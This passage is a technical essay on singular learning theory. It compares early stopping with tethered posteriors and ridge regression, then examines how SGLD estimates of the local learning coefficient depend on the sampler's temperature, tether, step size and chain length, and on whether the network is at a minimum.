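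A measurement's cutoff can easily differ from that of the training run that produced the network. With a million samples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, nβ/γ is about 72,000, so the measurement includes directions about seven times weaker than the weakest ones the network learns in a run with T = 10⁴. If the loss were quadratic, setting γ to about 7 would make the two cutoffs equal.

Weak directions have long been known to learn slowly. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the case of a linear network that learns from noisy examples. Each direction learns at a rate set by its own eigenvalue, so the time needed to minimise the training error is about one over the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. In the ten-direction example, this time would be 10⁹.

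The sloppy directions, which have small eigenvalues, also overfit the most if training continues. Noise in the training data shifts the final weight along each direction, with a variance inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. So test error can fall while the network learns the stiff directions and then rise as it fits noise in the sloppy ones. This overfitting is worst when there are as many samples as weights, because many eigenvalues are then tiny but nonzero. Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero form what Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace, where training never changes the weights.

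### Early stopping and ridge regression

Statisticians usually compare early stopping with ridge regression, which penalises large weights by adding ½κ|w|² to the loss. Along a direction of curvature h, the ridge solution lies a fraction h/(h + κ) of the way from zero to the unpenalised minimum. If κ = γ/(nβ), this fraction equals the one in the tethered formula.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge with gradient flow started from zero, setting κ = 1/T. No choice of κ makes the two fractions equal in every direction, but the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, at every T and for any set of inputs. If the true weights are random with no preferred direction, and each method uses its best setting, the error of the stopped weights is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.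 It can't be lower than ridge's because, when the weights and noise are Gaussian, the best ridge solution is the Bayesian posterior mean, and no estimator has a lower average error.

Early stopping is exactly equivalent to a penalty that, unlike ridge, depends on the data. If training stops at time T, the penalty's strength along a direction of curvature h is h/(exp(hT) − 1). This is close to 1/T for low-curvature directions, as in ridge, but exponentially small for high-curvature ones. At T = 10⁴, it is about 10⁻⁴ for a curvature of 10⁻⁵ and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a curvature of 10⁻³.

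Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered this penalty from trained models without assuming its values. Where a run stops, the penalty's gradient must cancel the loss gradient, which gives one equation per weight. For a regression with ten weights, they combined the endpoints of ten runs on different datasets to obtain the whole penalty matrix. When they fitted a single number instead of the matrix, it shrank during training, as the theory predicts. The approach worked less well for dropout, which switches off random units during training. A single ridge penalty explained little of the remaining gradient, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance.

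Early stopping and a ridge penalty are largely substitutes in practice. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) combined them in simulations with 40 samples and 100 weights. Stopping early helped only when the ridge penalty was below its best value, and it then brought the error close to that of the best penalty.

Which method predicts better depends on where the true weights lie. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that well-stopped gradient descent is never more than a constant factor worse than ridge when the true relationship is linear. In some of these problems, ridge is worse by a power of the sample size, even at its best setting. This may be because ridge leaves more of the distance uncovered in stiff directions, which matters if the true weights are large there. In the table, at a curvature of 10⁻³,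 ridge with κ = 10⁻⁴ leaves 9% uncovered, compared with 0.005% for the stopped run.

*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds instead that the best explicit penalty can be nearly as efficient as possible in settings where the best early stopping cannot be. Both results can hold, because early stopping can be somewhat worse every time and still be worse by at most a constant factor.

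### Frozen and spread-out directions

A similar count does not imply a similar distribution of weights. In the tethered posterior, the fraction for each direction measures how much the data have narrowed the variance allowed by the tether, so a fraction near zero means the posterior is almost as wide as the tether allows. In early stopping, the fraction measures how far one network has moved in that direction, so a fraction near zero means the weight has hardly changed.

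Suppose a direction has curvature 10⁻⁷ and training starts 0.8 away from the minimum. At training time T = 10⁴, the network is still 0.7992 away. A tethered posterior with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.9995 in that direction. In both cases, the direction adds about 0.001 to the parameter count. But the trained network's position depends almost entirely on where it started, while a sampler at equilibrium no longer depends on its starting point.

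(The tether does preserve something of the training run, since its centre includes whatever values the frozen weights happen to have.)

Training many networks from random starts doesn't reproduce the posterior either. Suppose the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around the minimum, so that they match the tether, and every run uses the same data:

| Curvature h | Posterior standard deviation | Standard deviation across stopped runs |
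|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | effectively 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.302 | 0.00005 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.707 | 0.368 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.000 | 0.999 |

In the sloppy directions, the stopped runs and the posterior now have the same distribution, but only because we chose a starting distribution equal to the tether. In the stiff directions, the stopped runs all end at the same point, whereas the posterior keeps some width because a finite nβ allows small increases in loss.

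This difference would badly distort an estimate of the learning coefficient. The coefficient calculated from the average excess loss is 2.25 for the posterior but only 0.11 for the stopped runs.

*An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related mismatch in infinitely wide networks. Gradient descent from a random start produces a sample from a Bayesian posterior if it trains only the last layer, but not if it trains every layer. This is because, when every layer is trained, gradient descent changes the network's function according to a different covariance from that of the functions at random starts.

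### Behaviour that depends on sloppy directions

A direction that is nearly flat for the training loss may still strongly affect the model's outputs on other inputs. For example, a linear model might have a feature that equals 1 in one training example out of ten million and 0 in the rest. With squared error, the curvature along that feature's weight is 10⁻⁷. If the correct weight is 1, a run that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.2008 by T = 10⁴, and one that starts at −0.5 reaches −0.4985. Their training losses differ by less than 10⁻⁷, but their outputs differ by 0.7 whenever the feature equals 1.

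Posterior samples would vary on this output, showing that the data did not determine it. A single trained network gives one answer, which comes from its random initialization, with no sign that another run would have given a different one. So a low effective dimension doesn't show that a network's behaviour is simple or predictable outside the training distribution. It may only mean that the data left much of that behaviour undetermined.

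Behaviour of this kind varies between runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that image classifiers that differed only in their random seed could perform substantially differently on corrupted images.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times on 460 hours of audiobooks. The share of words it got wrong differed across runs by 0.04 percentage points on clean held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings with more varied speakers. The run with the best audiobook score got the most words wrong on Common Voice.

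However, frozen starting weights can't explain the speech result, because all six runs started from identical weights. The seed affected only the data order and the dropout. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation in the main fairness measure remained. Ginjala and colleagues suspect that data order accounts for most of that remainder, though they did not rule out small differences in how the hardware adds numbers. Noise in the gradient steps can apparently push a network along directions that the training loss barely constrains. When training lasted three times as long, the differences grew somewhat instead of averaging out.

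### Training paths near a shared surface

The discussion so far suggests that trained networks should differ far more in their weights than in their predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that varied in architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, data augmentation, random initialisation and other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 saved networks.

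Each saved network assigns probabilities to ten classes for 50,000 training images, so it is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers looked for a few dimensions that would preserve the distances between these points. Three dimensions captured 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the distances are preserved, and 50 captured 98%. On test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. For a smaller set of 792 networks trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, the figures were 84% and 96%.

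By contrast, the weights of networks with different random starts did not lie near a shared low-dimensional subspace, even for one architecture. The share of variance explained by the top few dimensions fell in proportion to the number of starts. Frozen directions would produce this pattern, since every start adds its own displacement in directions that hardly affect the loss. But a network's symmetries, such as reordering its hidden units, would produce it too, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from frozen directions.

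Some of the low dimensionality arises because most networks start near equal probabilities for all classes and successful ones finish near the correct labels. For one convolutional architecture, an embedding built from four points (equal probabilities, the correct labels and two averages of partly trained networks) preserved the distances about as well as the original. The 50 dimensions describe differences in predictions among many networks rather than the loss around one of them, so they are not an estimate of 2λ.

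In their 2025 analysis of linear models, Mao and colleagues explain how such a surface can arise. They assume eigenvalues that fall by a constant factor e^c from one to the next, and consider the predictions along training paths from many random starts. Three quantities control how many dimensions the paths occupy:

- The slope c of the data spectrum determines how many directions training reaches in a given time. Random starts make a sizeable contribution only up to about direction number log(2T)/c, with T again the learning rate times the number of steps. For the ten-direction spectrum at T = 10⁴, this is 4.3, close to the counts of 4.74 and 4.50.
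- The size of the true weights relative to the initial ones determines how much the starts matter at all. If the initial weights are relatively small, the path towards the correct answers dominates and the surface has few dimensions for most slopes and training times.
- A longer training time brings weaker directions into play. With large initial weights, it therefore raises the dimension of the surface.

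Random starts can be far apart along a frozen direction and still contribute little here, because moving the weights along a direction of curvature h changes the training predictions only in proportion to √h.

The analysis extends to kernel machines, whose training errors also evolve linearly. The main reason to think it is relevant to deep networks is that linear classifiers trained on the same images followed a similar surface to the deep networks, even though the linear classifiers could not fit the training data perfectly.

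### What changes in a real training run

In a nonlinear model, the curvature at the end of training may not predict how far the weights have travelled. For example, if a single weight is replaced by a product ab, with loss ½h(ab − 1)², and a and b start equal with ab = 10⁻⁶, gradient flow takes a time of about 6.9/h to bring ab halfway to 1. The curvature at the solution is 2h, from which the quadratic approximation would predict a time of 0.35/h, twenty times shorter. Training takes longer because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both barely move while they are small.

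In the same example, gradient flow never changes a² − b², so the trained network keeps the initial value of that difference. A posterior would instead spread out along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is constant.

In classification, curvature can also fall during training. The loss in logistic regression flattens as predictions become confident, so a direction that was stiff at first may be sloppy later. If the model can separate the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights grow without limit as training continues.

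Ridge is then a rougher approximation to early stopping. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any smooth convex loss, the ratio of the lengths of matched gradient descent and ridge solutions is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. The distance between the two solutions can still grow without bound in logistic regression. The bounds on length and direction don't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

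Two training runs of a language model can move apart in their predictions, whereas on a fixed quadratic loss, two runs on the same data can only get closer together. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million weights. The predictions of different runs became more alike until about step 256, moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, and then slowly came together again, while the loss kept falling throughout. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they began.

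On rare words, the runs' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. Some increase is expected, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every word. But the result rules out a simple account in which training steadily erases differences between runs until only those along the slow directions remain.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of each step to the next, lowers the cutoff. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) studies a continuous-time version, for which the matching ridge penalty is 2/t² instead of 1/t. A tenfold longer run would then bring in two more directions of the example spectrum instead of one. The error with momentum is at most 1.54 times that of ridge, and within 3.5% of it on average when both are at their best settings. The cutoff falls less if the momentum fraction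 stays fixed. At the common setting of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large, so on long runs the cutoff is ten times lower but still proportional to 1/T.

Learning-rate decay has the opposite effect, because T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each of n samples once and halves its learning rate every n/log n steps. With a million samples, the rate halves about every 72,000 steps, and the full million steps give the same T as about 145,000 steps at the initial rate, so the later steps hardly lower the cutoff. Using each sample once also means that the number of steps can't vary separately from n.

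The optimiser Adam changes which directions are slow. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients can move much faster than expected from their curvature. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, runs with Adam late in training accounted for about 55% of the saved networks that lay far from the common surface. For a run with Adam, neither the number of steps nor the sum of the learning rates gives a single cutoff on the Hessian's eigenvalues.

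## What do practical estimators of the learning coefficient compute?

Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by randomly perturbing a trained network and measuring how much its loss rises. The standard estimator is designed to estimate the tethered coefficient at one finite nβ, rather than the limit that defines λ. Its sampler also takes only a limited number of gradient steps, which imposes a cutoff much like that of early stopping in training.

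### From trained weights to an estimate

The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps on small batches of data. The procedure is short:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Draw a batch of m examples, compute the gradient of its average loss L_m, and update the weights.
3. Repeat many times, discard the early part of the chain (the "burn-in"), and average the loss over the rest.
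4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

The update in the second step is

w ← w + (ε/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_m(w)] + noise

where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in each weight. The gradient term pulls the weights towards lower loss, the tether pulls them back to w*, and the noise pushes them in all directions equally. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the chain − loss at w*)

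With small steps and a long enough chain, the sampled weights follow the tethered posterior, so λ̂ approaches the tethered coefficient. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses from the gradient steps instead of evaluating the full training loss. Multiplying by nβ magnifies small errors in the loss. At nβ = 72,000, an error of 0.001 in the loss at w* shifts the estimate by 72.

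### Why the reference temperature is 1/log n

Watanabe originally wanted the free energy, which is hard to compute directly. Let F(β) be the free energy with the loss multiplied by β. Its derivative at each β is the posterior average of nL_n at that β. Since F(0) = 0 and F(1) is the ordinary free energy F_n, F_n equals the mean of those averages over β from 0 to 1. So at some β between 0 and 1, the posterior average of nL_n equals F_n.

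The posterior average of nL_n at inverse temperature β is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, and the free energy is about nL_n(w₀) + λ log n. These approximations are equal when β = 1/log n.

The exact value of β matters less for estimating λ alone. Watanabe's theorem, as restated in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), allows β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. β needs to fall while nβ grows as n increases. At β = 1, the chance fit to the training sample could change the answer by about as much as λ itself. Lowering β makes λ/β large compared with that change, and raising nβ improves the precision.

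The theorem guarantees that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over datasets tends to λ as n goes to infinity. The theorem does not bound the error at any particular n. For a single dataset, the expansion in Lau and colleagues' appendix contains a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which shrinks so slowly that going from a million samples to a billion reduces it by only 18%.

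The practical method also departs from the theorem's conditions by replacing the bounded neighbourhood of w* with a Gaussian tether, which penalises distance from w* but doesn't limit it. Lau and colleagues prove that the tethered free energy has its own coefficient, but they only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

No theorem covers the sampler either. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the solution. A deep linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N in its weights, so it violates this assumption when N exceeds one. Simple Langevin samplers provably diverge on some losses of this kind. Experiments show that SGLD gives sensible local answers anyway, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining why as an open problem.

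### Tests on deep linear networks

Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficients of deep linear networks, the largest models for which they are known. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. They drew each weight from a standard normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random lower rank. Each network generated its own data from inputs between −10 and 10, with no noise added to the outputs. In all runs, Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and batches of 500, and kept only the last 10% of the chain.

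| Approximate weights | Step size ε | SGLD steps | Samples n | Runs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by ordinary training. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't tabulate them. Some chains diverged to infinite or undefined values. The comparison excludes them, so the reported accuracy applies only to the remaining chains. In describing their compute use, Lau and colleagues report 600 runs, including failures, but the table adds up to 545. If all 55 missing runs diverged, 46 of those failures were in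 the largest networks.

Furman and Lau (2024) describe the same experiment in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They consider the question settled for deep linear networks, but think it can't be settled for nonlinear ones until mathematicians derive more exact values.

The test may compare two different coefficients, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the sampler started from a random one, whose coefficient may be larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this problem by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could compute exactly. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks with up to 100 million weights. Others were more typical, but computing their coefficients exactly became infeasible beyond about 10,000 weights.

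Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on these networks. Every sampler could get the right average at some step size, but plain SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where many chains diverged. Two adaptive versions, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes. They prefer the version based on the optimiser RMSProp, partly because its failures are easy to notice. It returns absurd or undefined values when the step is too large, whereas plain SGLD on a small language model could return plausible but wrong ones.

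The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but underestimated at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. A sampler could therefore create a spurious difference between two networks because one is more degenerate.

A larger problem with using these tests to support estimates on real networks is that the targets have exact low-rank singularities. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's most degenerate solutions, every nonzero singular value of the weight matrices lies between about 0.37 and 2.7. With inputs of ordinary size, the nonzero curvatures are then thousands of times larger than the tether's cutoff of γ/(nβ) = 0.000014, and the remaining directions have no curvature at all. A sampler can therefore pass the deep linear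 test without handling sloppy directions, where the curvature is small but not zero. The image classifier of Bauer and colleagues, by contrast, had a long tail of small eigenvalues with no gap.

### Exact values for small models

Deep linear networks also lack some forms of exact degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that these networks' learning coefficients always equal half the codimension of the set of best solutions, where the codimension is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ is minimized only at w = 0, which has codimension one, so the bound is 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4.

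*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) supplies test cases of this other sort. Its algorithm computes the exact local coefficient of any polynomial loss in two weights. It plots each term xᵃyᵇ as the point (a, b), adds everything above and to the right of these points, and takes the convex hull. The diagonal a = b enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and the coefficient is 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and the diagonal crosses it at δ = 4/3, so the coefficient is 3/4, which agrees with the addition rule.

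This shortcut can fail in badly chosen coordinates. For the loss (x − y)², it gives 1, but the correct answer is 1/2, as the loss depends only on x − y. Substituting y + x for y turns the loss into y², and the diagram then gives 1/2. Earlier methods searched for such substitutions but did not always terminate. The new algorithm terminates for every polynomial in two weights, with a bound on the number of steps.

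Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose these values as ground truth for calibrating samplers. In two-weight models, one can also compute the tethered coefficient by numerical integration, which separates sampling error from the gap between the value at finite nβ and the limit. Calibrating on such small models doesn't test whether a sampler can handle millions of weights.

### Step size and chain length

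According to Lau and colleagues, step size matters most. If the step is too small, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low, while a step that is too large causes numerical errors that make the estimate too high or makes the chain diverge.

For a quadratic loss, both effects have simple formulas. Along a direction of curvature h, let k = nβh + γ be the combined pull of the loss and the tether. After t steps from w*, the variance of the weight is approximately

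(1/k) · (1 − exp(−εkt)) / (1 − εk/4)

The correct variance is 1/k. The numerator accounts for the shortfall from stopping too soon, and the denominator accounts for the excess from taking large steps. This excess is 11% at εk = 0.4, and the chain diverges at εk = 4.

Consider again the ten directions with curvatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁹, with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1. The tethered coefficient is 2.25. With ε = 4 × 10⁻⁵, the expected estimate at the end of the chain is:

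| SGLD steps | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 2.16 |
| 100,000 | 2.31 |

The longest chain overshoots slightly because its steps are too large for the stiffest direction. The shorter chains miss directions they have not had time to explore, as a short training run does.

Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. With a sloppy spectrum, the rise can be too slow to see. In this example, the expected estimate rises by about 1% over the last 100 of 1,000 steps but is still 23% too low.

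In practice, this cutoff can restrict the chain more than the tether does. The chain explores a direction properly only if k is well above 1/(εt). In the largest deep linear tests, εt is 0.001, so the sampler behaves roughly as if γ were 1,000 instead of 1. A completely flat weight drifts only about 0.03 from its starting value, while the tether would let it spread to a distance of 1. The deep linear results still hold because k is very large in their curved directions.

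The sampler settings may matter more for an image classifier. Lau and colleagues measured a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600. The tether alone would put the cutoff at a curvature of 0.0002, but a 3,000-step chain raises it to about 0.36. On a digit classifier with 1.86 million weights, they obtained estimates of around 1,000, equivalent to about 2,000 fully counted directions. With the settings used for that classifier, any direction with curvature much below 0.04 would have added little to the estimate.

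A fixed step size also limits the range of curvatures one chain can handle. The step size ε must be below 4/k for the stiffest direction, and the number of steps t must exceed 1/(εk) for the weakest. The ratio of the largest k to the smallest can therefore be at most about 4t, and an accurate estimate requires a much smaller ratio. A chain of 200 steps covers fewer than three orders of magnitude. Adaptive samplers can extend the range, but they rescale individual weights, and sloppy directions usually mix many weights.

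Lau and colleagues choose the step size by monitoring the acceptance probability of MALA, a related sampler that rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical error. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their text recommends a larger step when acceptance is too low, which must be a slip, since smaller steps reduce the error.) This check detects steps that are too large but not a chain that is too short, because tiny steps would nearly always be accepted.

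### Batch size and tether

Small batches add noise to each gradient that the posterior does not contain. To test whether this noise affects the estimates, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA, which uses the full dataset, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed at every sample size tested, from 100 to 100,000.

That case was favourable because the labels came from the network itself without noise, so every example's gradient was zero at w* and gradients differed little between batches nearby. Both samplers also used the same step size, so they could share any error from incomplete exploration. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that varying the batch size had a negligible effect for a small transformer, but this model was also trained on synthetic data (noisy linear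 regression problems).

If the tether strength γ is too large, the tether overwhelms the loss gradient and the estimate no longer reflects the network. If γ is too small, the chain may move to a region of lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10 for problematic chains, but used 100 for a language model.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler settings on one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. The tethered formula predicts this when the log-eigenvalues are evenly spaced. The paper concludes that comparing estimates exactly with theoretical values is complicated and that comparing them with each other requires identical settings.

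Settings are not always this consistent, even within a single study. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) includes five experiments whose estimates are not on a common scale. The step size ranges from 0.00001 to 0.003, γ is 1 or 5, and the chains have between 400 and 2,000 steps. In the experiment with the smallest step, 1/(εt) is 50 while γ is 1, so the chain is again too short for the tether to matter. In two others with the same γ, 1/(εt) is 0.5, so the tether has more influence than the length of the chain.

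The tether also makes the estimate depend on coordinates. Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network against each other by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same, but they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand, using the known scaling factor. Nobody knows the equivalent factors for an ordinary trained network.

### Why researchers leave the reference temperature

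Sampling with the rule β = 1/log n takes much more computation for large datasets. Since nβ multiplies the gradient, a larger n requires a smaller step to keep the chain stable. Suppose the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 100 and γ = 1. At nβ = 72,000, the step must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the chain needs nearly two million steps to explore the region that the tether allows. At nβ = 22, the step can be about 0.002, and about 550 steps are enough. A larger nβ also increases the gradient error from minibatches relative to the injected noise, so the sampler needs bigger batches.

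Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m instead of n/log n, where m is the batch size. For their language model m is 100, so nβ is about 22. With n/log n and a million text sequences, it would be about 72,000. The settings listed for their smaller regression model imply an nβ of about 67, whereas m/log m would be 148.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use nβ = 30 with γ = 0.01. The results look very different side by side:

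| Measurement | nβ | γ | Loss difference resolved, 1/(nβ) | Tether's curvature cutoff, γ/(nβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues (n = 10⁶) | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.000014 |
| ResNet18, Lau and colleagues | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 22 | 100 | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| Regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 67 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
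| Regression transformer, Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |

All five measurements are called LLCs, but only the deep linear results come with evidence that the estimate is close to the asymptotic coefficient. The ResNet18 estimate uses the reference temperature, but chain length largely determines its cutoff. The last three are tethered coefficients at coarse precision. Of these, the estimates by Hoogland and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues have similar nβ, but their curvature cutoffs differ by a factor of several thousand.

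More recent work makes the choice of temperature explicit. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* defines an "estimated local learning coefficient" with n, β and γ as adjustable settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tunes nβ, γ and the step size, and rejects a combination if the loss along the chain has large spikes, fails to level off, or levels off differently in independent chains. It leaves open how best to tune them. These checks select for stability. A strong tether or a low nβ makes stability easier to achieve, so the checks can favour settings that leave out the weaker directions.

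*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) instead narrows the range of settings using deep linear networks with known coefficients. Its main purpose is to measure how training examples affect one another, so it then picks the settings that best predict the effect of removing an example. This checks the settings against an external result, but it doesn't check the estimates of λ.

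Some studies change the loss too. When Furman and Lau measure deep linear networks partway through training, they replace the labels with the network's own outputs so that each checkpoint is an exact minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) replaces the loss with regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. Each of these functions has a volume exponent, which may differ from that of the original training loss.

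### Using a coefficient measured at coarse precision

An estimate at nβ = 22, the value given by the reference temperature for a dataset of 100 sequences, describes a posterior based on very little data. The language model's loss is also averaged over the tokens (words or word fragments) in each sequence, so the data carry only as much weight as about 22 token predictions. Parameter changes that raise the average loss by much less than 0.046 per token barely lower the posterior density, however many tokens the model was trained on.

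This is still a valid measurement of how many directions matter at that precision, but it can't replace λ in the free energy formula. The tethered coefficient is the slope of the complexity term against log(nβ), so the complexity term at high precision depends on the slopes at all lower precisions. In the ten-direction example with γ = 1, the coefficient at nβ = 22 is 0.92. Multiplying it by log(10⁶) gives 12.8, but the actual complexity term at nβ = 10⁶ is 24.6. Using the coefficient at nβ = 10⁶, which is 3.25, gives 44.9, so even an accurate measurement at the right precision doesn't give the correct complexity term when multiplied by log(nβ).

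Researchers mostly use the estimates for comparison. Lau and colleagues compare estimates for ResNet18, whose true coefficient is unknown, and Carroll and colleagues compare the complexity of two competing solutions to the same regression task. A constant bias would not affect these rankings. In the deep linear tests, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the adaptive samplers preserved the true order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, and could often preserve it at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

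A ranking of solutions by estimated learning coefficient at one precision may not hold at another. Suppose solution A has three directions of curvature 1, and solution B has two of curvature 1 and four of curvature 0.0001. With γ = 1 and nβ = 30, the coefficients are 1.45 for A and 0.97 for B. At nβ = 72,000 they are 1.50 and 2.76, and the asymptotic values are 1.5 and 3. A is therefore more complex at coarse precision, and B at fine precision. The ranking is sure to hold across precisions only if one solution has at least as many directions as the other with curvature above every relevant cutoff.

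Trends over training have a similar weakness. With fixed settings, a rising estimate means that more directions have crossed the cutoff or that those near it have become stiffer. The asymptotic coefficient changes only when the degeneracy itself changes. If every curvature in the ten-direction example fell by a factor of ten, the estimate at nβ = 10⁴ would drop from 2.25 to 1.75 while λ stayed at 5. A sudden change in the estimate can still be a useful sign that something happened in the network, but it doesn't show whether the network became simpler or its loss merely became flatter.

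Repeating the measurement at several values of nβ and γ, with long enough chains at each setting, would help to distinguish these cases. A ranking that holds at every setting does not depend on one choice of cutoff. If the ranking reverses, the values of nβ and γ where it reverses show how stiff the responsible directions are.

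## What does an estimate mean when the network is not at a minimum?

A checkpoint saved partway through training usually lies on a slope, where a small step can still lower the loss. It has no LLC, because the LLC is defined only at a minimum. The standard estimator still returns a number there, but much of it can come from the slope and from the penalty that keeps samples near the checkpoint.

Researchers often apply the estimator to networks that are not at a minimum. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which measures parts of a small transformer during training, acknowledges that the checkpoints are unlikely to be minima and treats the order of the estimates as more reliable than their values. Hoogland and colleagues report in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a retitled version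 of their transformer study, that a strong enough tether keeps the estimates stable throughout training. They say that explaining this stability is an open problem.

### A slope without curvature

Suppose the loss near the checkpoint w* is exactly linear, so that moving the weights by x changes it by g·x, where g is the gradient. The tethered sampler then has density proportional to

exp(−nβ g·x − |x|²/(2r²))

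Completing the square gives a Gaussian as wide as the tether but centred at x = −nβr²g. The sampler slides downhill until the tether's pull balances the slope. Its average loss is then lower than the checkpoint's by nβr²‖g‖², and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = −(nβ)² r² ‖g‖²

A volume exponent can't be negative. This result, which Cai derives, depends only on the steepness of the slope and the sampler's settings.

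The estimate reaches −1 when the gradient has length 1/(nβr). That length is 0.000014 with the settings Lau and colleagues used for large deep linear networks (nβ = 72,000 and r = 1) and 0.45 with Hoogland and colleagues' language model settings (nβ = 22 and r = 0.1).

Estimates can also be negative at a true minimum if the chain moves to points with lower loss. Besides a stronger tether, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps or a shorter chain, though both risk too little exploration. On a slope, all three keep the chain near its starting point, which can make the estimate less negative without making it a measure of degeneracy.

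### Adding curvature

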